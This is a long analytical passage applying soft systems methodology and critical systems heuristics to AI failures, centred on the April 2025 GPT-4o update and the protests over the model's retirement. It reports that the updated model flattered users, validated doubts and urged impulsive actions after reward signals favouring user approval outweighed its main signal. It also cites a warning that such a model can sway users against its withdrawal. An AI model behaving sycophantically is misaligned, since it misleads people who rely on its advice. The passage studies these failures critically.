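- Which party can impose an outcome, and do the others trust it to do so fairly?

Engineers can answer most of the technical questions from logs and experiments. Answering the procedural questions requires release records and the memories of those who signed off. Answering the human-relational questions requires talking to people, preferably one at a time, as Linstone's *The Multiple Perspective Approach* recommends for the organisational and personal perspectives.

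### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published enough about one failure for outsiders to apply these questions to it. On Thursday 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users in ways the company had not intended. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

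The technical explanation concerns training, where OpenAI combines several reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how memory was used and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

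An invented example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and feedback has 0.2, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.58. If each has a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, even though the answers and the people judging them are the same. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the main signal's weight is below 0.625.

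OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related matters, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model. This time, some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against favourable figures and released the model because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had also expected the changes to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and its release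 notes said too little about what had changed.

The third group of causes lies in what people wanted from ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that users were seeking deeply personal advice from it more than they had even a year earlier. Flattery does little harm in an answer about a holiday itinerary, but it can do much more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also conceded that one default personality could not suit every preference among 500 million weekly users.

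### The protests when the model went away

Users' attachment became much easier to see in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit user who said the older model had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and had preferred the older model's warmth. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when by its count only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build their own versions.

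In a press release, the #keep4o community complained that critics saw sycophancy where its members were using a "sophisticated cognitive prosthetic". The protesters were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn within days. OpenAI had treated excessive agreement as a defect, while these users regarded a warm and accommodating model as an aid that let them function. More data on how often the model agreed with people would not show which description is right.

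In *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) found that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective campaign during the August protests. The study used a narrow sample of 1,482 English-language posts on X, from 381 accounts over nine days (The Decoder, *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*). People who post under a protest hashtag are probably more attached to the model than the average user who preferred it.

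People can also dismiss a complaint by calling it "attachment". Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* found that many critics of GPT-5 objected to its general performance and to losing the choice of model, while its defenders attributed the objections mainly to emotion. An investigator who attributes the whole protest to human-relational causes makes the same mistake, because complaints about performance are technical and complaints about withdrawal without notice are procedural.

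Researchers have tested one technical complaint, some users' claim that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 responses from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, and found no statistically significant difference in empathy (p = 0.115). This is evidence against the complaint but doesn't settle it, because the test used the smaller GPT-5-mini and a clinical rubric may not measure what users meant by empathy. OpenAI also adjusted the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to the feedback.

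### Recording the links

The table below labels each cause from the April episode and gives its most important link to another cause, because a list under three headings would leave out how the causes affected one another.

| Cause | Dimension | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings became an extra reward signal | Technical | Users' liking for agreeable answers |
| Several changes together weakened the main signal | Technical | Staff testing each change separately before combining them |
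| No release test measured sycophancy | Technical or procedural | Relevant research that had not reached the release process |
| OpenAI preferred trial results to testers' doubts | Procedural | Trials that also measured what users liked |
| Personality problems were not a formal reason to block a release | Procedural | Safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users |
| People sought personal advice from ChatGPT | Human-relational | Greater harm from a flattering answer |
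| Users wanted different things from one default | Human-relational | A single set of weights for everyone |

The link in the fourth row matters most. The new training signal rewarded answers that users liked, and the trial then checked whether users liked them, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. An investigator who recorded only the category labels might recommend better weights to the engineers and a stricter sign-off to the managers, but leave both groups relying on the same measure.

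The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others. The behaviour improved when OpenAI restored the earlier model, although the users and the release process stayed the same, so something in the update was clearly responsible. It is less certain which part of the update was. OpenAI described its account of the reward signals as an early assessment, and its post reports no experiment in which engineers retrained the model with one change removed at a time. The evidence for the procedural causes comes from OpenAI's own description of its decision. That description is unflattering enough to be credible, but the testers might describe the decision differently.

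### Do two analysts sort the same way?

The missing sycophancy test could be classed as a technical or a procedural cause. An engineer may see a gap in the test suite, while a manager may see a procedural failure because the company didn't adopt research it already had. If analysts often disagree like this, a count of causes by dimension depends as much on who classifies them as on the failure itself.

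Researchers who sort interviews or documents usually check their sorting by having two people code the same material independently. In an invented example, coders A and B each sort the same 50 causes, drawn from several incidents, and give each cause exactly one label.

| | B: technical | B: procedural | B: human-relational | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: technical | 19 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| A: procedural | 1 | 11 | 3 | 15 |
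| A: human-relational | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total for B | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50 |

The coders agree on 38 of the 50 causes (76%), shown along the diagonal. They would agree on some causes even if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions. A uses "technical" for 25 causes and B for 20, so by chance both would choose it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the time. The corresponding figures are 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for "procedural" and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for "human-relational". Chance agreement is the sum of the three, 0.35.

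Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.63.

On the widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, though they admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only 50 causes, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.81. In *Authentic Intelligence in Digital Strategy Systems* (2026), a study of how managers keep control of automated decisions, two researchers independently coded a fifth of the interview transcripts and reached a kappa of 0.78. Their categories were different, so that figure is only a rough guide to what careful coders can achieve.

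The pattern of disagreement is more useful than the kappa score. In seven of the twelve disputed cases, B chose "human-relational" and A chose something else. The coders should review those seven together and tighten the definition before sorting any more cases. If a cause belongs in two categories, they can keep one main label for the calculation and record the other as a link. A high kappa would not show that the labels were right, since two engineers from the same team might agree almost perfectly and both overlook the users.

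### Other ways to divide the same kind of failure

Recent studies of AI failures in workplaces use other categories. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, August 2026) follows a chatbot that gave hospital staff quick access to rosters, drug information and guidelines. In a pilot in the emergency department, it cut the time to find a roster from two or three minutes to under ten seconds. The hospital introduced it more widely in December 2023 and shut it down in February 2025.

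The study used five elements (goals, people, processes, technology and infrastructure) within a wider context of stakeholders, finance and regulation. It recorded each problem as a misalignment between elements. For example, the hospital moved its rosters to a new application that could not connect to the chatbot for technical and regulatory reasons, so the chatbot lost its most popular content. Yeow and colleagues call this a first-order misalignment. Users who could no longer find the right person to contact then left, which they call a second-order misalignment.

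A three-way sort would have worked less well here. The roster application was neither part of the chatbot nor a rule for running it, so an investigator who looked only at the model, its release process and its users could have missed it. But Yeow and colleagues acknowledge that another framework might have drawn more attention to power relations between managers and clinical staff, which the human-relational questions cover directly.

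A second scheme sorts problems by when they appear. In *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) identified eleven challenges from fieldwork at an English social welfare organisation, a review of 22 long-term studies and workshops with 15 practitioners. Most belong to one of three stages, when staff gather data, interpret the tool's output or start to act on it, and the rest run through the whole process. One challenge at the interpretation stage is a mismatch of objectives. For example, child welfare workers may want to know about immediate danger, while the tool predicts the longer-term risk of another referral.

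That mismatch would be hard for the two coders to put in one category. The prediction target is technical, but managers may have fixed it early without consulting the case workers, which is procedural, and the two groups have different priorities, which is human-relational. Sorting by stage avoids having to choose among these categories and helps an investigator decide where to observe, but it is less helpful for deciding who has to change something. People can also still disagree about the stage. The practitioners in the workshops first sorted the challenges separately and then had to resolve their differences.

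Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, come closest to the three dimensions, with technical, human and organisational parts. They work on safety-critical systems, and their example is an AI tool that warns operators when leaking hydrogen is about to reach a flammable concentration. A traditional risk assessment lists accident scenarios with the likelihood and harm of each. Flehmig and colleagues add a variable for how well the parts fit together:

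STA = *f*(STA<sub>tech</sub>, STA<sub>human</sub>, STA<sub>org</sub>).

STA stands for sociotechnical alignment and takes a value above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 reduces the estimated risk, and a value above 1 increases it. The value falls below 1 only if all three parts are in good order, so an excellent monitoring system cannot make up for untrained operators. This rule is sensible for comparing two designs, but a single number is less useful for diagnosis because two systems with the same score could need different repairs.

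The three dimensions are useful for sorting the causes of an alignment failure because they correspond roughly to who can act on each: engineers on technical causes, the people in charge of releases on procedural ones, and the parties to a disagreement on human-relational ones. Investigators should add a category for causes that fit none of the three, such as a new regulation or another department's software.

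### The objection that the split repeats the mistake

If engineers go wrong by treating social problems as technical ones, a method that begins by separating the two seems unlikely to help. Linstone quotes two systems analysts, Tomlinson and Kiss, who made a similar complaint in 1984 about the false assumption that analysts could usefully isolate the mathematical part of a problem from its human and organisational elements. Linstone also quotes Valeri Legasov, a senior Soviet nuclear scientist, on the Chernobyl accident. Legasov asked "Is that human or technical?" about the engineers' failure to design for the operators' sequence of errors, which the engineers did not believe anyone would commit.

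The thumbs-up signal is also hard to classify. It is data that OpenAI's engineers weighted and trained on, but it came from millions of people saying what they enjoyed hearing. Calling it technical makes it easy to overlook the people who gave the feedback.

People can also use labels to pass on blame. In a project on farming in China's Shaanxi province, Linstone found what he called a "responsibility merry-go-round", in which officials blamed individuals, farmers blamed the scientists' unrealistic models, and analysts blamed rigid organisations. A company could easily reproduce this by sending technical causes to one department and human-relational causes to another.

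Brocklesby reports that Gerald Midgley, another systems theorist, also worries that people who use one framework both to understand a situation and to evaluate it are unlikely to notice evidence against the framework. Midgley calls this "pattern blindness". An investigator who starts with technical, procedural and human-relational categories will tend to find causes of all three kinds.

The usual reply is that the causes are separated only for analysis. Reinmund and colleagues sort their eleven challenges this way but stress that the challenges often overlap in practice. They also show that, without such a distinction, some researchers explain failures by designers' poor understanding of social life and others by the limits of the technology, and neither explanation can account for the cases the other describes. An investigator who has to ask about all three kinds of cause is at least less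 likely to stop at the first plausible answer.

This argument supports asking about all three kinds of cause more strongly than it supports sorting the answers into three categories. It holds only if investigators record the links between causes, keep the causes that fit no category, and discuss the whole table with everyone who has to act on it. In the GPT-4o case, the engineers who set the reward weights would discuss it with the testers whose doubts OpenAI overrode, and investigators would ask users what they had meant by a thumbs-up.

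## Running a soft systems inquiry, step by step

A table of causes can explain a failure without helping people agree on what to do next. Soft systems methodology (SSM) addresses this problem by comparing several models of purposeful activity with what actually happens.

This section follows an imaginary inquiry in which OpenAI asks a small team how it should change and retire the models people use, with GPT-4o as the case to learn from. The inquiry's definitions and conceptual models draw on OpenAI's statements and on studies of users' posts, but nobody from the groups concerned has corrected them, which would be a serious fault in a real inquiry.

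### Seven stages or four activities

Checkland set out the same SSM process in two main forms, as seven stages in 1981 and as four activities in 1990. Each root definition in the third stage is a single sentence describing what a purposeful activity does, how and why.

| Seven stages (1981) | Four activities (1990) |
|---|---|
| 1. Enter the situation; 2. Express what it is like | Find out about the situation, including its culture and politics |
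| 3. Write root definitions; 4. Build models from them | Build models of relevant purposeful activities |
| 5. Compare the models with the situation; 6. Define desirable and feasible changes | Debate the situation with the help of the models |
| 7. Take action | Take action |

The seven stages are easier to teach because each ends with something to show. But Checkland's thirty-year retrospective (2000) explains that they fell from favour because they looked like a recipe to follow in order. In practice, people usually go back after the comparison in stage 5 to find out more, and often to build another model.

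Experienced users start from the situation and use whichever parts of the method help. At a one-day conference on mergers in Britain's National Health Service, the afternoon discussion groups ignored their agenda and swapped anecdotes. Checkland and two colleagues had half an hour over tea to prepare the closing session. They skipped the root definition and sketched a simple model of how the public, the government and health services depend on one another. They then added the five main issues they had overheard to the model and used it to structure the final debate.

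A team using SSM for the first time should follow the seven stages, returning to earlier ones whenever it needs to. The stages' definite outputs also help anyone who judges the inquiry later. The four activities suit people who have run several inquiries, or situations that are changing too quickly for a fixed plan. Checkland's projects took anything from a few hours to more than a year. In either form, SSM requires more than a rich picture. Checkland endorses the researcher Holwell's stricter definition, which requires models of purposeful activity, each built from a declared worldview.

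### Finding out about the situation

Investigators begin with a rich picture, an informal drawing of the main people, structures, processes and disagreements. Checkland and Poulter give the example of a new headteacher who must choose a provider for school meals after the school has overspent its budget. A woman leaving the current caterer wants the contract for her own new firm. Some parents want healthier food at no extra cost, and the pupils want burgers and chips. The chairman of the governors, who heads a catering company, urges the headteacher to run the meals at a profit. A drawing shows all these relationships on one page, whereas a reader would have to piece them together from prose.

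A rich picture for GPT-4o might have ChatGPT in the middle, with ratings flowing from a crowd of users to the engineers who set the reward weights. Expert testers stand beside the launch decision, saying that the model feels slightly off. The users include a novelist who has built a working day around GPT-4o, someone asking it whether to stop taking medication, and a programmer who doesn't know which model is answering. The picture should also include things that OpenAI may have thought trivial. At the launch of GPT-5, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and a member of its technical staff later wrote on X that they hoped the model "dies soon". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how such remarks became part of the dispute.

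The main choice in drawing the picture is what to leave out, and an analyst working alone will leave out whatever they haven't noticed. Checkland's group therefore took its pictures back to the people in them and asked what was wrong or missing. One picture of the dealings between a health authority and a hospital was so tangled that it became known as "the briar patch", but it worked well in a second round of interviews. If nobody outside the team has changed anything in the picture, the team probably hasn't shown it to the right people.

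Three further analyses accompany the drawing. Analysis One identifies who fills three roles. The client caused the inquiry to happen, the practitioner carries it out, and the issue owners are everyone the practitioner regards as concerned about the situation or affected by it. One person can have several roles. In the GPT-4o inquiry, the client might be the executive responsible for ChatGPT. The issue owners would include that executive, the engineers, the testers, the safety researchers, paying users, and people harmed by a flattering answer.

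Checkland and Poulter recall a senior manager at RAND, the American research organisation, saying that its analysts serve a decision-maker with legitimate power. In SSM's terms, that makes the client the only issue owner and excludes most of the worldviews before the inquiry begins. A list of issue owners who all work for OpenAI would have nearly the same effect.

Analysis Two covers the roles in the situation, the behaviour people expect in each role (norms), and the standards they use to judge that behaviour (values). OpenAI's expert testers had a recognised role in April 2025, and staff called their work "vibe checks". The norm seems to have been that testers gave impressions but decisions rested on the figures. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch on qualitative signals even when user trials look good. An investigator would want to know whether the testers believe this commitment,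 because a company can change its rules much faster than its norms.

Analysis Three concerns power. Investigators ask what people need to get their way, which Checkland and Poulter call the "commodities" of power, and how people obtain, use and protect these commodities. In one consultancy, two managers disagreed in a joint interview, and one dismissed the other as "NKT", short for "never knew Tom". Tom was the firm's late founder. The investigators realised that people who had known him formed an unstated upper rank, and that change was unlikely to succeed without their support.

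At OpenAI, good trial results were a commodity of this kind in April 2025, since they outweighed the testers' judgement. Control over which model answered users was another. Wu notes that from September 2025 the service could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, regardless of which one the user had selected. Users' own commodities were their subscriptions and the publicity of a protest, which helped bring GPT-4o back in August but did not prevent its removal in February. Recording these commodities does not redistribute power, and some commentators have called SSM "managerialist".

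Checkland and Poulter keep one dated file for Analysis Two and another for Analysis Three, and add to them after every meeting, every document they read and every drink in the pub. If the files contain little beyond the organisation chart, or the last entry dates from the first week, the investigators have stopped learning about the situation too early.

### Writing the root definitions

The formula for a root definition is "do P by Q in order to achieve R", where P is what the activity does, Q is how, and R is why. In Checkland and Poulter's simplest example, a householder paints the garden fence (P) by hand (Q) to improve the look of the property (R). Q must be a believable way of doing P. Asking patients for their views, for example, would not be enough to define a population's health-care needs.

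Three root definitions for the GPT-4o inquiry might read as follows:

- **Product team:** a system to make ChatGPT's answers more popular with its users, by training on their ratings and releasing the updates that do well in small trials, in order to make the assistant more useful to them.
- **Safety team:** a system to make ChatGPT safe to confide in, by testing each update for flattery and emotional over-reliance and holding back any that fail, in order to protect the health and judgement of people who ask it for advice.
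- **Attached users:** a system to carry established ways of using a model through a change of model, by giving notice, trying the replacement with the people who will have to use it, and keeping the old model available until they are ready, in order to preserve what they have built up through long use.

Perhaps nobody at OpenAI holds the first view in so pure a form. The company weighs correctness and safety as well as popularity, and many of its staff presumably sympathise with all three definitions. Each definition contains only one worldview so that people can see what that worldview implies.

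The safety definition has two sources. In its account of the April update, OpenAI raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. On that view, the protests are evidence of a hazard.

This makes the third definition the hardest to write fairly. A safety researcher might define the users' purpose as "a system to maintain emotional dependence on a chatbot", but few users would recognise that description. Their posts suggest a broader purpose. Lai found signs of attachment to the model as a companion in about 27% of the August 2025 posts and signs of dependence on it for work in about 13%, with 6% showing both. One user called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and described its sudden removal as a blow to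 that business.

Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o (a post could count towards two), 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and, like Lai's, represent protesters more than users in general. The figures are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts. In a check on 200 posts, one human coder's agreement with the majority of five models was moderate to substantial for the main reasons (kappas between 0.52 and 0.80).

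The investigators must also choose each activity's boundary. Checkland's group at first wrote definitions that matched existing departments, such as "a system to carry out research and development". In a petrochemical company, they learned more from "a system to innovate in the petrochemical industry". Research, production and marketing each carried out some of its activities, and nobody carried out the rest. Checkland calls the first kind of definition "primary task" and the second "issue-based", and advises using both.

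A definition that merely describes the existing organisation is a mistake. "A system to run the ChatGPT product department" would produce a list of what the department does, and comparing that list with the real department would reveal no differences. The attached users' definition avoids this because it requires users, engineers and product managers to act together, and no single department is likely to contain all three.

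### Checking a definition with CATWOE

CATWOE is a checklist of six elements that a root definition should cover. It is easiest to start with the transformation (T) and the worldview (W), then fill in the other four.

- **C, customers:** the people outside the activity who benefit from it or suffer because of it.
- **A, actors:** the people who would carry it out.
- **T, transformation:** the thing that goes in and the changed state in which it comes out.
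- **W, worldview:** the assumption that makes the transformation worth doing.
- **O, owners:** whoever could stop or change the activity.
- **E, environment:** the outside constraints that the activity takes as given.

The full entries for two of the definitions are below.

| | Product team | Attached users |
|---|---|---|
| C | Users who get answers they like; users harmed by answers they like | Users with established routines or attachments; users who wait longer for improvements because old models take up staff time and computing capacity |
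| A | Training engineers and product staff | Users, with the staff who release and retire models |
| T | An assistant with its present level of approval → the same assistant with a higher level | Established uses threatened by a change of model → the same uses, intact after the change |
| W | What people rate highly is good evidence of what helps them | People add value to a model by learning to use it, so a more capable successor may not replace it |
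| O | OpenAI's leaders, who approve launches | OpenAI's leaders, who can withdraw the old model |
| E | Competition, finite computing capacity, the company's safety rules | OpenAI's control of the model, finite computing capacity, the company's safety rules |

The transformation causes the most mistakes. The input must come out in a different state. Checkland complains of students who turn "need for food" into "food", though a need cannot become food. The product team could easily make the related mistake of writing "user ratings → a better model". The assistant is what changes, and the ratings are a resource for changing it. Checkland says that confusing inputs with resources is the most common error, and it appears often in published work.

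The entry for C (customers) is suspect if it lists only people who benefit. In the table, the customers of the product team's activity include both the users a pleasing answer has helped and those it has harmed.

The O row shows why the third definition would be difficult to put into practice. The activity exists for users, but it continues only as long as OpenAI's leaders permit it, and they may not share the worldview behind it. A few protesters tried to change this arrangement. In about 3.5% of the posts in Wu's study that made a demand, users asked for long-term preservation or independent use of the model, for instance through open weights, which would let people run it on their own computers. Most demands were about OpenAI's behavior and left the company in charge.

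### Measures and an activity model

Before building the model, investigators decide how they would know whether the activity was working. SSM uses three criteria. Efficacy is whether the transformation produces its intended result. Efficiency is whether it does so using the fewest resources. Effectiveness is whether the result serves the longer-term aim, the R of the root definition. In Checkland and Poulter's example, a headache pill is efficacious if the pain goes away, inefficient if it is expensive or slow, and ineffective if the headache was a symptom of something more serious that now goes untreated.

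The April update was efficacious by the product team's definition, because people in the trial liked it. But OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The update was therefore ineffective, even by the team's own standard of usefulness.

An invented trial shows how the three measures might work for the attached users. Suppose 200 regular users move from an old model to its replacement. After a month, 170 of them can still do everything they used the old model for, so efficacy is 85%. The 200 users have spent an average of nine hours each rewriting prompts and correcting unfamiliar habits, and the total of 1,800 hours is a measure of efficiency. Only 110 say they would rely on the new model as much as they did on the old one, so effectiveness is 55%. A company that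 looked only at efficacy would think the change had gone well.

An activity model lists what people would have to do to carry out the root definition, and shows which activities depend on others. Checkland and Poulter suggest seven activities, give or take two, because people can keep about that many in mind at once. An experienced practitioner should need about twenty minutes to build one. The model below comes from the attached users' definition.

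| | Activity | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out which established uses rely on the current model | – |
| 2 | Agree with users what each use needs to keep | 1 |
| 3 | Tell users what will change, when and why | – |
| 4 | Try the replacement on those uses, with the people concerned | 2 |
| 5 | Let users move when they are ready, with the old model still available | 3, 4 |
| 6 | Make arrangements for uses that the replacement cannot support | 4, 5 |

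Every SSM model also has a standard set of controls. Someone defines the three measures, someone monitors activities 1 to 6 against them, and someone acts if the results are poor. People reading the model should start with the activities that don't depend on any others, here 1 and 3.

The model's builders check it by asking whether every phrase in the root definition leads to an activity and whether every activity comes from the definition. Activity 6 follows indirectly from the promise to keep the old model until people are ready, since some of them may never be. "Obtain approval from the launch committee" would fail because nothing in the definition requires a committee. Anyone who adds one is probably describing how OpenAI works today.

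Checkland says that an SSM model is not a model "of" anything. The most persistent misunderstanding of SSM is to treat its models as descriptions of the real situation. An operational researcher's model of a factory is such a description. It should match the factory, and the researcher tests it by feeding in past data. Checkland found that the people who know a situation best often have the most trouble with this difference. In one manufacturing company, the distribution manager kept slipping into describing his own department.

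### Comparing the models with what happened

Investigators can use the models in several ways. The least formal is to pin them to the wall and refer to them during a discussion. Another is to write a story of how events would go if people followed the model, and compare it with what happened. Checkland and Poulter did this in a chemical company that treated the start-up of every new plant as if it were the first. The most common way is to draw a grid with the model's activities down the side and questions along the top. The questions are whether anyone does the activity now, who does it and how, how else they could do it, and whether people there would want more or less of it. Filling in every cell becomes drudgery, so the group should move quickly to the questions that get a reaction.

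Activity 3 has a clear answer for GPT-4o. Some users complained in August 2025 that the model had vanished without warning. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before the final retirement in February 2026. The group could discuss whether two weeks is long enough for someone who has organised a business around a model, and who at OpenAI would know.

Activity 5 is less clear. Paying users had access to GPT-4o between August and February, but after the September change another model sometimes answered. The safety team could regard the switch as a success, because a person in distress reached a model better suited to the conversation. To an attached user, the service had taken away the old model while appearing to keep it. In Wu's study, about 21% of the posts that made a demand objected to switching or to other interventions in the model's behaviour.

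Activity 6 leads the investigators to developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. In March 2025 the company said it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's version to a dated model, a fixed copy that later updates would not change. When Wu wrote, there was no such copy of the later GPT-4o, and the most recent fixed version was from November 2024. The investigators would have to ask OpenAI whether it had decided against making the copy or whether nobody had been responsible for making it.

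The group would go through the other two models in the same way. The product team's model would include collecting ratings, weighting them, training a candidate, running a trial and releasing the version that users prefer. The safety team's model would start with finding out what people confide in ChatGPT, followed by defining the harms to look for, testing for them, and giving someone the authority to stop a release. The next table shows the most useful thing people could notice with each model.

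| Model | What people notice with it | Why they would miss it with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Almost everyone had moved on before OpenAI retired GPT-4o | The other models concern people at risk or attached to a model, and leave out those who are content with the newest one |
| Safety team | An answer can harm someone who likes it, and in April the testers' doubts were not a formal reason to stop the release | Both of the others treat users' approval as a sign of success |
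| Attached users | Withdrawing a model can do damage even if its replacement is better | The other activities end when a satisfactory update is out, so nobody checks whether earlier uses survived |

In the second row, the product team and the attached users both assume that users are good judges of what helps them, although they were on opposite sides when GPT-4o disappeared. This assumption is in doubt only in the safety team's model. OpenAI's product managers and the protesters could therefore have debated for a long time without anyone raising the main lesson of the April update.

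The first row also needs care because even OpenAI's figure of 0.1% would mean 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure also does not measure how much any of them would lose.

Checkland and Poulter consider even the word "comparison" dangerous, because it suggests that reality falls short of a perfect model. If the group's notes say "OpenAI fails to perform activity 2", someone has mistaken the model for a standard. The activity is missing, but the group may decide not to add it, because agreeing requirements with every attached user would be slow and the safety team might not want to preserve some of the uses.

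### Looking for changes that people can live with

The debate should lead to changes that are desirable, meaning that people can argue for them from the models, and culturally feasible for these particular people, given their history and distribution of power. Analyses Two and Three provide most of the evidence for cultural feasibility.

Checkland and Poulter think that groups rarely reach consensus except on trivial matters, and they illustrate accommodation with the British coal strikes of the 1970s. During the strikes, some miners still went down every mine every day to keep the pumps running, because a mine that floods is lost. Both sides were willing to fight over pay but not to destroy the industry. This accommodation limited the damage without settling the dispute.

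Asking a group directly for an accommodation rarely helps. Checkland and Poulter suggest proposing particular changes instead and watching how people react. They divide change into structures, processes and attitudes. Leaders can alter a structure by decree, so they tend to do it too often. New processes take more thought, and nobody can reliably predict how to change an attitude. In one publishing and printing company, the two halves argued constantly about where to print its magazines. Merging the two halves was not an option, but people from both agreed to staff a small part-time unit to handle such issues. The chief executive hoped that working together would gradually change how each side saw the other.

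OpenAI made one change that looks like an attempt at accommodation. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, user feedback led to new controls in ChatGPT that let people choose a friendly style or adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of its answers. The company cited these improvements as a reason it could now retire the old model. The product team could keep everyone on current models, and users could recover some of the manner they missed.

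The controls did not satisfy the most committed users. Posts under the protest hashtag peaked around the retirement in February, after the controls had arrived. The reasons in Wu's study suggest why. A warmth setting addresses complaints about style, but it does little for users who want to keep using a particular model or who object to having no say. But people who were content with the controls had no reason to post, so the protest cannot show how many users accepted the arrangement.

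The demands in the same study leave more room for agreement than the slogan "keep 4o" suggests. Of the posts that made a demand, 58% did not ask for GPT-4o to stay or return, though some of these asked for something close, such as the right to remain on a chosen model. The most common demand, in 46% of the posts that made one, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users and take responsibility for the effects. Wu has not yet tested how reliably the demands were coded, so these percentages are less certain than those for reasons. But if they are roughly right, OpenAI could have met a large share of the demands and still retired the model.

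The imaginary team might put three proposals to the group. The first is to keep GPT-4o permanently for anyone who wants it. This is desirable in the attached users' model but not feasible, because OpenAI has already rejected it and the safety team would object to preserving a model it considers harmful.

The second is a fixed minimum notice period before any retirement, during which volunteers try the replacement on their own work and the company publishes what they find. OpenAI has said it will sometimes invite interested users to test updates before a launch, so this would extend an existing commitment. It would not satisfy a user who regards the old model as a companion, but it might be tolerable to one who needs time to move a business to the replacement.

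The third concerns the switch to another model in sensitive conversations. The safety team could still switch models when it sees signs of danger. In return, ChatGPT would tell the user immediately, without being asked, and OpenAI would publish how often it happens and let users report mistaken switches. The safety team might worry that a notice would upset someone already in distress. Attached users would still lose their chosen model when many of them want it most. Neither side would get what it asked for, and the group's reactions would show whether both could tolerate the compromise.

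Some changes also need what Checkland and Poulter call enabling action. In British hospitals in the early 1970s, they found that nothing would change without the support of senior doctors, so winning that support became part of the work. At OpenAI, an investigation would probably need early support from whoever allocates computing capacity to older models. The investigators should also agree in advance how to judge whether the change has succeeded, though Checkland and Poulter warn that people seldom have an answer ready.

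This last step may have gone wrong if the team reports that everyone now agrees, which usually means somebody has stopped voicing objections, or if one of the parties has never seen the accommodation. The team could invite OpenAI's staff to a meeting and use posts to find users who are attached to the model, but someone who made a bad decision because ChatGPT flattered them might not know the cause and would be unlikely to come forward.

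## Asking who was left out: the twelve questions of critical systems heuristics

In a soft systems inquiry, someone who made a bad decision because ChatGPT flattered them counts as an issue owner only if the investigators happen to think of them. Ulrich's critical systems heuristics (CSH) addresses this problem by having its users ask who and what a plan takes into account, and who will bear the consequences without having had any part in the plan.

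Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) write in *Critical Systems Heuristics* that users of soft systems methodology compare their models with the situation as they perceive it. Users of critical systems heuristics (CSH) also question the perceived situation, because someone has already chosen what belongs in it, for example when drawing a rich picture.

### Why experts cannot settle a boundary

In an invented case, a software firm uses OpenAI's model to write letters for landlords who want a tenant to move out. The firm looks only at its customers and correctly reports that 90% of the 1,000 landlords are pleased with their letter. A tenants' adviser looks at the 1,000 tenants who received one and correctly reports that 15% left without learning that they had a right to stay longer.

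The firm and the adviser have made different boundary judgements, which affect both the facts they consider relevant and what they value. If only landlords count, the relevant facts are about speed and ease, and a good letter does what the landlord asked. If tenants count too, someone has to find out what happened to them, and a good letter must also be fair. New facts can also change boundary judgements. Ulrich and Reynolds point out that people who learn how fuel use affects the climate may change their minds about what would count as an improvement in traffic policy.

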